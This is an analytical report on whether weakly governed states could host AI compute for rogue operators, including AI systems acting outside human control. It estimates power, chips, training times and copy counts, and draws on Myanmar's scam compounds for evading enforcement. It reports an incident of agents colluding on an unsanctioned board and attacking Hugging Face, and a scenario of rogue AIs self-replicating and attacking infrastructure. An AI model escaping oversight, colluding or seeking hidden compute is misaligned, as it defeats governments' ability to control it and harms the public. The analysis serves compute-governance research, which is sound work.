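# Could weakly governed states physically host strategically significant AI compute?

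## The question and the units it is measured in

AI systems run on specialised chips in data centers, the largest of which use as much electricity as a city. Compute is the capacity of those chips to do the arithmetic that AI needs. Almost three-quarters of the world's compute is in the United States and about a tenth is in China, and either government could close a data center on its own soil. Anyone who hopes to control AI through its hardware therefore needs to know whether the chips could run instead in a country whose government cannot or will not shut them down.

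An AI system acting outside human control would need chips to run on, and so would people running AI in defiance of other states' rules. The term "rogue operator" covers both. A weakly governed state is one that cannot, or does not, reliably enforce rules on what people build and run on its territory. Could any such state house the machines of a rogue operator that defied the major powers?

The question matters because chips have a physical location. *Compute North vs. Compute South* (Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, 2024) sets out the reasoning behind "compute governance", the idea of regulating AI at the data center. The hardware for a large model is easier to observe than algorithms or data because it fills buildings and draws megawatts, and the state where those buildings stand has jurisdiction over them. Other states can pass laws about a foreign data center but will struggle to enforce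 them. Compute governance therefore largely depends on how well the host state can enforce its own laws. If the host state has the legal power but lacks inspectors, courts or police, other states can use only trade controls, pressure or force.

### Able to host and willing to host

Whether a country can physically host a data center is a separate question from whether those in power would let a rogue operator run one. Germany could supply everything a large site needs, but it could also shut the site down with a court order. A militia might leave an operator alone for years in a province that has no working substation. The physical question concerns electricity, cooling, network links, chips and skilled people, which an operator needs even where the local authorities are friendly.

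The current locations of data centers are a weaker guide to physical capacity than one might expect. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin, 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute across 85 countries and finds that production costs differ by only 12 to 20 percent between them, because hardware makes up most of the cost and sells at a world price. Several developing economies could produce compute cheaply, but modest frictions cancel out the advantage. Buyers want enforceable data rules, stable regulation and credible power contracts, and lenders want much the same.

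Some of those obstacles affect only operators that sell compute. A rogue operator has no customers to reassure about data protection, though it still needs money and steady power. So a country without AI data centers may lack only customers' trust. But a cost model cannot show that any particular country has 100 MW to spare.

### Chips, arithmetic and electricity

Most AI chips are graphics processors (GPUs), which were first made for drawing images, or custom designs such as Google's TPUs. A cluster is a set of chips networked to work as one machine. Training is the long computation that produces a model, and inference is running the finished model to produce output. A copy is one running instance of an AI agent, and many copies can share the same chips. A site too small to train a leading model may still run a great many copies of one that somebody else trained.

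A FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on two numbers. People measure the computation used to train a model in FLOP and a chip's speed in FLOP per second. Nvidia's H100, which went on sale in 2023, has a theoretical top speed of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second on 8-bit numbers, according to *AI Chip Users Documentation* from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. Most large developers now use 8-bit numbers, a low-precision format. One H100 running at its theoretical top speed for a year would perform about 6 × 10²² FLOP, but in practice chips run well below that speed.

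Because chips differ, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents, or H100e. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides a chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. The ratio for a seventh-generation TPU is about 2.3, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e. This method compares specifications and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which matter a good deal for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a November 2026 estimate that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while its 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold. H100e figures therefore tend to understate what new chips can do for an operator whose main aim is to run copies of a model.

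Electricity figures can refer to IT power, which runs the computers themselves, or facility power, which also includes cooling and losses and is what a grid or generator has to supply. In late November 2026, Epoch AI listed 96 AI data centers with a total of 15.1 GW of IT power and 19.6 GW of facility power, a ratio of 1.3. At individual sites, facility power was 20 to 50 percent higher than IT power. These figures are capacities, and average consumption is usually 60 to 80 percent of capacity.

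### Four reference sites

Four sizes of site, stated as facility power, make the question concrete: 1 MW, 10 MW, 100 MW and 1 GW.

An H100 uses about 1.3 kW including its share of the server around it, and about 1.7 kW with cooling and losses at the average ratio, so one megawatt of facility power supports roughly 590 H100s. For newer chips, large sites are the best guide. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, has 1,019,000 H100e on 824 MW of IT power, and SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis has 1,112,000 on 946 MW. Both come to about 1,200 H100e per megawatt of IT power, or a little over 900 per megawatt of facility power.

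| Facility power | H100s housed (2023 generation) | H100e with Blackwell-class chips, as at Abilene | Rough hardware cost (H100s, bought new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 590 | 900 | $12–24 million |
| 10 MW | 5,900 | 9,000 | $120–240 million |
| 100 MW | 59,000 | 90,000 | $1.2–2.4 billion |
| 1 GW | 590,000 | 900,000 | $12–24 billion |

The figures in the H100 column could be off by a fifth either way. Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that a data center draws about twice the rated power of its chips, which would give about 700 H100s per megawatt. A badly cooled site would hold closer to 500 per megawatt.

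Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100's. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment think tank, estimates that Abilene was running 100,000 GB200 chips on more than 200 MW by December 2025. That works out at about 2.5 H100e per chip. But each chip draws much more power, so the gain at a fixed power supply is only about half. Chips newer than Blackwell would raise the column further.

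A data center's compute can depend as much on its choice of chip as on its power supply. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, has more IT power than any other known AI data center, at 1,037 MW, but ranks third in compute, with 818,000 H100e. It uses Amazon's own Trainium2 chips, each with about two-thirds the compute of an H100. Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Chinese chips, has 7 percent of the compute of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. That is about 78,000 H100e, a little below the 100 MW row of the table.

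The costs are the least certain numbers. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts the price of an H100 above $20,000. The low end of each range covers only the chips at that price, and the high end assumes that servers and networking double the cost. The ranges exclude buildings and power equipment. Newer chips don't change the cost per megawatt much. AMD's MI355X, a competitor to Blackwell, sells for $25,000 to $30,000, and if it matches the GB200's 2.5 H100e, a megawatt's worth costs around $10 million. Amazon pays less, perhaps $4,000 for a Trainium2, because it designs the chip itself.

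A rogue operator would also be bidding against firms with a lawful use for the same hardware. Phillips-Robins and colleagues calculate that a 100 MW Blackwell site earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity. They call a site of that size large, but no longer big enough for frontier training.

### Where the compute is now

Epoch AI estimates that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were operating. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives a similar total of 17.1 million. Both totals are already out of date. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the compute added each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If sales grow at that rate in 2026, the total sold will be about 50 million by the end of the year.

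The newest country shares, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, are based on customs records and domestic production data. As of 27 October 2026, 72 percent of AI compute since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI estimate, for May 2025, gave China 15 percent, but it was based on the performance of known clusters, so the two figures don't show that China's share fell.

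All other countries together have about 18 percent. Applying that share to the total sold by the end of 2025 gives roughly 3.6 million H100e. A single new 1 GW site would increase that by a quarter.

Ownership is as concentrated as location. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) points out that a machine's location does not determine who uses it, since many clusters are open to customers over the internet. A rogue operator might rent chips in Texas under a false name. That would be a serious problem, but the chips would still be in a place where a capable government could switch them off.

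The number of countries with any AI compute is harder to pin down. In October 2023 Lehdonvirta and colleagues went through the websites of six large cloud companies, three American and three Chinese, and recorded which of their 187 "regions" (local groups of data centers) offered Nvidia GPUs. Thirty-nine countries had a region, and 30 had one with GPUs, counting Hong Kong separately. The authors sorted the world into three groups:

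- The "Compute North" had chips suited to training, the H100 or its predecessor the A100. It comprised the United States, China and 15 others, nearly all of them rich.
- The "Compute South", 13 countries, had only the V100 of 2017, which is adequate for inference.
- The "Compute Desert" was everywhere else. South Africa was the only African country with a region at all.

Their interviews with ten experts suggested a reason for the pattern. Developers lose little by sending training work to a distant country, so cloud companies build a few very large sites for training and spread inference chips out to be near users.

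Some countries in the middle have since moved up. Malaysia had one region with V100s in 2023 and now has DayOne's Nusajaya site, which has 473 MW of IT power and is the fifth largest in Epoch AI's list. The United Arab Emirates had three regions and no GPUs in 2023. It now ranks first in Phillips-Robins and colleagues' comparison of ten countries' attractiveness to builders, before accounting for the recent war with Iran. Australia, Italy and South Korea belonged to the Compute North, yet as of June 2026 none had a publicly known major AI site in operation. A count of regions shows whether a country has chips, but little about how many it has. China, with 27 GPU regions to the United States' 22, has about a seventh as much compute.

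Africa, the poorest part of the desert, has changed far less. It has 0.6 percent of the world's data center capacity, counting data centers of every kind, according to Africa Confidential's *Data centre boom hits power shortages* (7 August 2026). If its share of AI compute were the same, it would have had just under 100,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about what one 100 MW site with Blackwell chips would hold.

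The 2023 census left out private clusters, which matters for the question of rogue operators. Russia and Iran are absent from it only because none of the six companies offered GPUs there. One of the experts thought that any smuggled chips in China were probably in private clusters, since a cloud company that offered them openly would risk its dealings with Nvidia. Even Epoch AI's much fuller inventory, which relies on satellite images and permits, covered only an estimated 44 percent of global AI compute in September 2026. The rest is mostly ordinary commercial hardware that nobody has mapped yet, but a country's absence from these datasets is weak evidence that it has no chips.

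### The argument in steps

The claim that a weakly governed state could host strategically significant compute is really a chain of claims:

1. Some amount of compute is enough for a rogue operator to do serious harm, or to hold out against the major powers.
2. At least one weakly governed state would shelter a site of that size, or would fail to stop it.
3. The operator could get enough electricity there, month after month.
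4. It could keep the chips cool in the local climate.
5. It could connect the site to the outside world well enough for the work it has in mind.
6. It could bring the chips into the country, although one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the leading ones and exporting states restrict their sale.
7. It could find people to build the site and keep it running, and spare parts for them to use.
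8. Outsiders would not notice the site in time, or would notice it and be unable or unwilling to put it out of action.
9. Premises 2 to 8 hold for the same place, at the same time, at the size that premise 1 requires.
10. Therefore a weakly governed state could host strategically significant compute.

Premise 9 is easy to overlook, but the necessary conditions may be spread across different countries. One may have the river, another the absence of police and a third the fiber-optic cable. A larger site also makes premise 1 easier to grant but nearly every premise from 3 onward harder. The argument therefore needs a site size large enough for premise 1 and small enough for the others, and such a size may not exist.

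## How much compute would matter

How much compute a rogue operator would need to do serious harm, or to hold out against the major powers, depends on what it wants the chips for. It might want to train a model as capable as the best ones, or only to run many copies of a model that somebody else trained, or it might need to keep pace with opponents who have their own chips.

How much power a site needs depends on what its operator wants to do. About 1 MW is enough to run a thousand or more copies of a leading downloadable model. Training a model close to the best current ones takes about 100 MW, and keeping pace with the United States would take tens of gigawatts.

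### Training a model near the frontier

The length of a training run depends on the number of chips and on how fast each one really works:

training time = total FLOP ÷ (number of chips × FLOP per second per chip)

An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. No training run reaches the peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) assumes that chips achieve 40 percent of peak speed, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. At that rate, ten thousand H100s would take about 290 days to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. The H100's peak speed on 8-bit numbers is twice as high, so training in 8-bit could roughly halve that time.

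The assumed speed gives plausible training times for past models. *Slowdown After 2028*, an essay on the limits to scaling, estimates that the leading models of 2024, such as GPT-4.5, used about 100,000 H100s and possibly 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The formula gives 87 days for such a run.

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP is a useful yardstick because Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, recently disclosed that most of those it released in 2026 used less compute than that, and many used considerably less (Kaplan, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, 2026). The figure includes the reinforcement learning that follows initial training on text, as backslashN notes in a LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Outsiders had generally assumed more, according to remarks by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

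The table applies the formula to the four reference sites, all with Blackwell-class chips (900 H100e per megawatt) and the same assumed speed.

| Facility power | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 11 months | 9 years | 26 years | 130 years |
| 10 MW | 1 month | 11 months | 2.6 years | 13 years |
| 100 MW | 3 days | 1 month | 3 months | 16 months |
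| 1 GW | 8 hours | 3 days | 10 days | 7 weeks |

GPT-4, which OpenAI trained in 2022, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so a 10 MW site could repeat that run in two months. Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended that regulation of large developers' models start at 10²⁵ FLOP instead of 10²⁶. Even a 1 MW site could exceed the lower threshold within a year.

The two right-hand columns are included because "most" allows exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, notes that Anthropic's statement is consistent with its largest models, Claude Mythos and Fable, having used more than 10²⁶. Nesov assumes 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for a bigger model whose training Anthropic has postponed until January 2027. If those guesses are right, a 100 MW site could have trained Fable 5.0, released in June 2026, in about three months, while the bigger model would need closer to 1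 GW.

This assumes the operator uses compute as efficiently as Anthropic does. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it gets more out of its compute than its competitors do. An operator without Anthropic's methods would get a weaker model from the same 10²⁶ FLOP.

The table also leaves out everything before the final run, including the smaller experiments and "derisking runs" that Berg and Ho say developers carry out before scaling up. Anthropic's spending gives an idea of the difference between one run and a whole research programme. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. A 10²⁶ FLOP run takes about 70 million H100-hours, which would cost $140 million at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, so one quarter's spending would pay for about 70 such runs.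 Much of the money presumably went on serving customers, but if only a tenth went on research, it would still pay for seven runs a quarter.

An operator could skip some of the experiments by copying published methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek showed in 2024 how much compute good methods can save. According to Epoch AI, the final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, while Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took 30.8 million chip-hours on H100s. A 1 MW site with 590 H100s could repeat DeepSeek's run in six and a half months but would need six years for Meta's. Yet the techniques that helped DeepSeek most work best at large scale, so a small operator would gain less from them.

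A model trained at a 10 MW site would be out of date by the time it was finished. A 10²⁶ FLOP run started today would take about eleven months, and by then the operator could probably download a better model for free.

### How fast the largest sites are growing

The largest AI data centers are growing quickly. In September 2024 the largest, Colossus 1 in Memphis, had about 100,000 H100e. A 100 MW site with Blackwell chips would hold nearly as many today. Epoch AI calculates that the size of the largest site has doubled every seven months since September 2024. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, which uses a longer data series, gives a doubling time of nine months. Meta's Prometheus site reached 760,000 H100e in May 2026, and Colossus 2 has since passed a million. On current plans, Meta's Hyperion site will have 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

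A 100 MW site would have been 90 percent the size of the largest data center in September 2024. It would be about 8 percent the size of the largest today and, if Hyperion opens on time, a little over 2 percent in early 2028. Sites of this size are no longer rare, even outside the compute hubs. For example, Oracle's data center on Batam, an Indonesian island near Singapore, has about 84,000 H100 equivalents.

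Compute at the largest site has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, partly because chips have improved. The record for power at a single site has doubled every ten months, according to Epoch AI, or grown about 2.3-fold a year. An operator with a fixed power supply would therefore fall behind by a factor of about 3.3 a year if it kept its old chips. Even if it could replace them all every year with the best available, it would fall behind by a factor of about 2.3, because its opponents are adding power.

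A government that treated AI as a national emergency could assemble much more compute. In July 2025, Berg and Ho estimated that a project on the scale of the Apollo programme, at about $244 billion a year, could bring together 27 million H100e in the United States by the end of 2027. The project would draw 7.4 GW and could complete a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. The 1 GW reference site would need about nine years for the same run, even using 8-bit numbers. Berg and Ho were not predicting that such a project would happen.

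However, a site keeps its abilities when somebody else builds a larger one. An operator whose model can already break into computer networks may not care that a better model exists elsewhere.

### Running a population of copies

Several companies publish the weights of their models, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with enough chips can download and run them. In early December 2026 the best of these open-weight models was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that a publicly available closed model had first reached the same score on a common index 93 days earlier. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, and several other flagship open-weight models since 2024 were roughly two to six months behind at release.

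The open models' true lag may be longer than three months because, as Raschka notes, companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. Rankings also depend on the test. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, gave Kimi a score of 55 in October, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. But Kimi came 13th on Agent Arena, which ranks models by how well they carry out long tasks for real users (问舟, 2026, *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*). Agent Arena is the more relevant test for an operator that wants working agents.

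The operator could also improve the model it downloads. Moonshot made Kimi K3.1 Pro by giving an earlier model, K3, a large extra round of reinforcement learning. On Agent Arena, which measures how much better a model does than the average one, the margin rose from 0.9 percent for K3 to 5.1 percent for K3.1 Pro. Someone else with the expertise and a good supply of training tasks could train the published weights further in the same way.

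The chips have to hold the model in memory to run it. Its 2.8 trillion parameters take up about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision, or about 1.4 terabytes when compressed to 4 bits each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 18 of them have just enough for the compressed weights. Each running copy also needs memory for a record of the text it has read and written so far. Four ordinary servers, with 32 H100s between them, would have about 1.16 terabytes left for these records. They would draw around 55 kW including cooling and cost roughly $1 million. A 1 MW site could power 18 such groups.

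The number of copies that a site can run at once is then:

copies = chips × tokens per second per chip ÷ tokens per second per copy

The speed per chip used here is estimated from the model's design, not measured. Kimi uses only about 104 billion of its parameters for each token, a piece of text averaging about three-quarters of a word. Each of those parameters takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP. An H100 doing only these operations at its 16-bit peak would produce nearly 5,000 tokens per second. Real chips produce far fewer because they must repeatedly fetch parameters from memory and because agents must read long files as well as write. A high case of 1,000 tokens per second and a low case of 100 should cover most possibilities.

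A reasonable figure for the speed of one copy is 50 tokens per second, nearly 40 times as fast as a good typist. At that speed, each H100 runs two copies in the low case and 20 in the high case.

| Facility power | H100s | Groups of 32 H100s | Copies, low case | Copies, high case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 MW | 590 | 18 | 1,200 | 12,000 |
| 10 MW | 5,900 | 184 | 12,000 | 120,000 |
| 100 MW | 59,000 | 1,840 | 120,000 | 1.2 million |

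Blackwell chips could run about 50% more copies based on their arithmetic speed alone, and probably more than that because they also have more memory. An operator could also fit in more copies by running each one more slowly. Moonshot makes the opposite trade, selling access to a version of Kimi that runs two to three times faster at twice the normal price.

Memory limits how many copies can run at once. In the high case, 640 copies share each group of 32 chips, which leaves each copy less than 2 gigabytes for its record of the task. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* advertises a model that can take in a million tokens at once, and an agent that used much of that capacity could need considerably more memory.

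Prices also suggest that the low case is more likely. Moonshot charges $10 per million output tokens. At that price, an H100 produces $3.60 worth of text per hour in the low case and $36 in the high case. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' estimate of revenue from a 100 MW Blackwell site works out to about $3 an hour per H100e. This is only a rough check, because customers also pay for input tokens and prices include a profit. But it would be surprising if a typical chip earned ten times that much.

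One recent case suggests that a population in the low thousands, such as 1,200 copies, can do real damage if the model is good enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The comparison is loose because the agents ran on OpenAI's models, not on a downloaded one. McCandlish said that rules that relied only on the 10²⁶ FLOP threshold had failed to cover the incident.

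*AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline*, a fictional scenario with forecasts attached, describes larger populations, with about 100,000 rogue AIs at large in November 2026 and about a million by April 2027. Seventy percent only earn money, legally or illegally, and 20 percent work on cyberwarfare. Only 3 percent pursue destructive goals at first, but they attack power grids, water plants and ports, and poorer countries suffer the most. The scenario's rogue AIs mostly rent chips from cloud companies around the world. If 100,000 of them had to run in one place, on a model like Kimi, they would need about 85 MW in the low case and 8.5 MW in the high case.

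These rogue AIs lack the compute to improve themselves significantly. They can fine-tune their models and write better software around them, but they stay well behind the leading companies. A population of them can therefore be large enough to cause a great deal of trouble but far too small to train its own successor. Whether it remains dangerous depends partly on whether others keep publishing better model weights.

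### Keeping pace with opponents

A site's significance also depends on its share of the world's compute. If chip companies have sold about 50 million H100e by the end of 2026, a 100 MW site would hold 0.18 percent of the total and a 1 GW site 1.8 percent. AI 2027's 2025 *Compute Forecast* projects 100 million H100e worldwide by December 2027, and so far it looks roughly on course. At that rate, a site that did not grow would lose about half its share in a year.

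The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* makes the most detailed argument that a small share of compute is not very dangerous. In its scenario, governments delay superintelligence (AI smarter than humans in every way) until 2040. The plan lets the public see all AI research but puts large clusters under supervision. States find nearly all existing chips (98.5 percent, according to *Introducing Plan A*), but in one branch of the story China keeps a hidden project with the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips.

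In this scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, and roughly half goes to AI research and development. The hidden project therefore has 0.25 percent of the world's compute, or 0.5 percent of what everyone else uses for research. It needs more than a decade to do work that the leading companies would finish in about a year if they were racing.

The reasoning is that AI progress comes from more compute and better algorithms, and that finding better algorithms also takes compute. A project with few chips can run few experiments and cannot carry out the largest training runs. It could catch up by using ideas from open research, so the plan's supervised companies are supposed to improve their models mainly by adding compute, since a hidden laboratory can't obtain a warehouse full of chips as it can a published idea. Some algorithmic advances are also hard to transfer,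 such as large libraries of training tasks, software tuned to particular hardware, and methods that work only at great scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) give some support to the claim about compute. They start from METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI agent can complete, measured by how long the task takes a human. Time horizons and compute both grew at steady exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In their model, spending on compute also contributes to the discovery of better algorithms, so growth in time horizons is proportional to growth in compute. They acknowledge that their experimental evidence is limited. If they are right, an operator with a fixed stock of chips and no access to other people's discoveries would soon stop making progress.

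A slow hidden project could still do harm. At the speed assumed earlier, 500,000 H100e could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in six days, so the project could repeat the training of a typical 2026 Claude model about 60 times a year. It is slow only compared with a world that has 400 times as many chips. It would need about 550 MW of facility power, more than five times as much as the 100 MW reference site.

Anthropic's disclosure has given critics of *AI 2040* a new argument. According to the commenter backslashN, the plan treats public algorithms as safe because states would monitor every cluster big enough to use them. If a frontier model takes less than 10²⁶ FLOP, unmonitored clusters may already be big enough. Another commenter on the same post concludes that hidden projects are easier than *AI 2040* assumes, and that a pause could not last as long.

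Nesov answers that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and, as Nesov guesses, methods discovered since then make training about three times as efficient, a model as good as Fable 5.0 would still take 10²⁶ FLOP, and a better one would take more. For the 10 MW site, that improvement would cut the training time from 2.6 years to 11 months, and another threefold gain would bring it below four months. The relative-share argument would not reflect this change, since the site's share of world compute would have stayed the same or fallen.

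The disagreement is about where better algorithms will come from. McCandlish expects that as AI systems take over more of the research on algorithms, capabilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow. Whitfill and colleagues' model assumes that this process cannot run away, so it is not evidence against a runaway. If AI research comes to depend mostly on the intelligence of the researchers, a few thousand copies of a capable AI system in a small data center might make more progress than their share of chips suggests. But they will make little progress without other people's published work if research continues to depend on large experiments.

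Relative share is also a poor measure of some kinds of harm. An operator trying to invent better AI than its opponents would almost certainly fail at any of the four reference sizes, but one using its copies to break into hospitals or power companies has to beat only those organisations' defences. Most of the world's 50 million H100e are busy with other work and do little to protect a hospital with an old computer system.

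## What weak government offers an operator, and what it exposes a site to

Even a 1 MW site can run only while everyone able to close it leaves it alone. Weak government may make that more likely, but some kinds of weakness protect an operator much better than others.

### What counts as weak government

The political scientist Thomas Risse uses the term "area of limited statehood" for a place where the central government cannot enforce its decisions or lacks a monopoly on force. It applies to areas rather than whole countries. A government may rule its capital firmly but hardly govern a border province, or collect customs duties everywhere yet have no working building inspectors. Areas of limited statehood can still be orderly, because an armed group, a company or a church may make the rules and provide services instead.

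For a data center, a simple test is whether the government would order the closure of a site that broke its rules, and whether anyone would carry out the order. A place can fail this test in four ways:

- The state cannot enforce its rules. It has the law and perhaps the wish, but no police or soldiers who can reach the site. Other states can lend some, or ask permission to act themselves.
- The state will not enforce its rules. It could reach the site but leaves it alone, perhaps for the income or to annoy a rival. Other states have to change the government's mind.
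- The operator has bought the officials. The government may want to close the site, but the people who would have to do it are taking the operator's money. This protection lasts until somebody pays more or the officials lose their jobs.
- No state controls the territory. An armed group decides what happens there, or nobody does. The recognised government can still consent to a foreign operation on land it doesn't hold.

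Published indices are a poor guide to which of these applies. The World Bank's Worldwide Governance Indicators combine the opinions of households, firms and experts to score countries on six dimensions, including government effectiveness, rule of law and control of corruption. The Fund for Peace's Fragile States Index adds up twelve scores, some of which, such as those for refugees and population pressure, have little to do with a government's ability to close a building. Both indices give one result for a whole country, so they can miss a lawless region in an orderly state, and neither distinguishes a government that cannot act from one that chooses not to.

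### A permissive state and a militia town

The United Arab Emirates is a useful test of the definition because it is very welcoming to AI builders but firmly governed. It plans 5 GW of AI data centers, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The president's brother, the national security adviser, controls G42, the company leading the project. The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology.

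The UAE's openness is a policy that its government could reverse. The United States has already used its control of the chips to get a concession. A rogue operator in Abu Dhabi would need the continued support of the government, which could shut the operator down at any time. By the test above, the UAE is not weakly governed, although a strong state could shelter a rogue operator on purpose.

The scam compounds on Myanmar's border with Thailand are much closer to what a rogue operator would want. Criminal gangs, many of them Chinese-run, use these compounds to defraud people around the world by phone and internet, often with trafficked workers. One of the best known is Shwe Kokko, a town protected by a militia with long ties to Myanmar's military junta. Karen News' *Junta demolishes more telecom scam buildings in Shwe Kokko* (2026) describes an inspection of more than 300 illegal structures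 there, 77 of which were reportedly used for scams. The number of buildings is weak evidence of how much computing equipment is there, since scams rely more on phones, laptops and workers than on server rooms.

In February 2025 Thailand stopped selling electricity across the border at five points, about 20 MW in total, and also cut off fuel and internet connections. Many compounds switched to diesel generators. The compounds had shared the Thai supply with whole towns, so no single compound can have drawn close to 20 MW. Their experience is therefore some evidence about sheltering a 1 MW site and perhaps a 10 MW one, but very little about a 100 MW one.

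The authorities have repeatedly tried to close the compounds. On 11 June 2026 the junta announced that it had demolished 56 of the 77 high-rise buildings on its list in Shwe Kokko. A resident quoted in Burma News International's *Myanmar junta claims it demolished nearly 60 cyber scam buildings* said that these were empty shells on the riverbank and that the crews had avoided active sites. By 6 July the junta's count was 69. Residents said the campaign was staged to protect the income of the military and its allied militia, according to Burma News International's *Scam Operations Persist in Myanmar’s Myawaddy Despite Junta’s Staged Crackdowns*.

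Some of the pressure was real, but the gangs moved. After the Karen National Union, a rebel group, drove scammers out of one village, the scammers began putting up buildings in another, on land held by a different militia. Karen News' *Telecom scam networks in Myawaddy Township preparing to resume operations after relocation* (2026) reports that some of the buildings were ready within about a month. Shwe Kokko's own militia hired vehicles at premium rates and provided armed escorts for operators leaving the town (Burma News International, *Myanmar Militia Relocating Chinese Scam Operations to KNU Territory Near Thai Border*). In November, DVB's *Exodus in Karen State's Shwe Kokko as Chinese-run cyber scams relocate* (2026) reported that more were leaving for Payathonzu, a border town farther south.

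These gangs have benefited from at least two of the four kinds of weakness. Militias control the territory, and the junta, if the residents are right, doesn't really want to close a business that pays it. An illegal enterprise with dozens of buildings has survived long after its location was widely known, because nearby armed groups were making money from it.

A data center would be harder to move. A 1 MW site with 590 H100s would have about 74 servers weighing around ten tonnes in total, which one or two trucks could carry. But the operator would have to leave most of the power and cooling equipment behind and find another building that already had both. At 100 MW, the servers alone would weigh nearly 1,000 tonnes, so the operator would probably have to stay and depend on its protectors staying too.

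### How weak enforcement gives shelter

International law allows a state to regulate its own companies even when they operate abroad. The United States could therefore order an American company to close a data center in a country that has no inspectors, even if the host government can't or won't close it.

Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, estimated how far this route might reach. They collected 775 existing and planned data center projects in 123 countries outside the United States. American companies operated 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of total investment. Among projects with a reported AI use, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Projects operated by Chinese companies accounted for 5 percent of total investment, which the researchers think is an underestimate. The shares are approximate because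 the data end in 2024 and use investment as a stand-in for compute.

An operator looking for shelter would therefore have to avoid American cloud companies as well as capable governments. It would need its own chips in a building run by people whom no major power could easily compel. More than half of the projects in the dataset had no identifiable operator, but that probably reflects gaps in public information more than a large supply of such buildings.

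The site could also pay for local protection. Phillips-Robins and colleagues' revenue estimate for a 100 MW site works out to nearly $2 million a month per megawatt. A rogue operator would struggle to find customers at normal prices, but even a tenth of that revenue could make the site an important source of income for a local commander.

### The trouble with having no courts

This kind of income also gives the protector a reason to take over the business. The chips in a 1 MW site would cost at least $12 million new, and a militia could sell them instead of collecting rent. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) notes that H100s and H200s are portable enough to smuggle, which also makes them worth stealing. An operator can't sue a militia or go to the police about the theft of chips it wasn't supposed to have.

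The same problem affects every promise the operator relies on. A power company may sell its electricity to someone else, or a contractor may take a deposit and disappear. Companies avoid building data centers in such places partly for this reason, as Lokshin found when modelling where compute gets built. Weak states also tend to have unreliable grids. The operator can pay for generators and guards, but then it depends on fuel deliveries and on the guards' loyalty. An AI system acting without human partners would be especially vulnerable, since it would have to trust armed men it could pay only remotely.

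Local alliances can also change. The Karen National Union decided to drive the scammers out of a village it controlled, even though they were no more criminal than before.

For now, a rogue operator can avoid most of these difficulties by renting. At $2 an hour for each chip, 590 H100s would cost about $10 million a year, less than the price of buying them, and the landlord would deal with the power cuts. Some landlords disclose little about their tenants, according to *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026). In "colocation" data centers, which have about a fifth of the world's computing capacity, several companies install their servers in one building and may not know who the others are. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed that American cloud companies verify the identity of foreign customers who train AI models, but Shah and Feldman call the proposal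 effectively dead.

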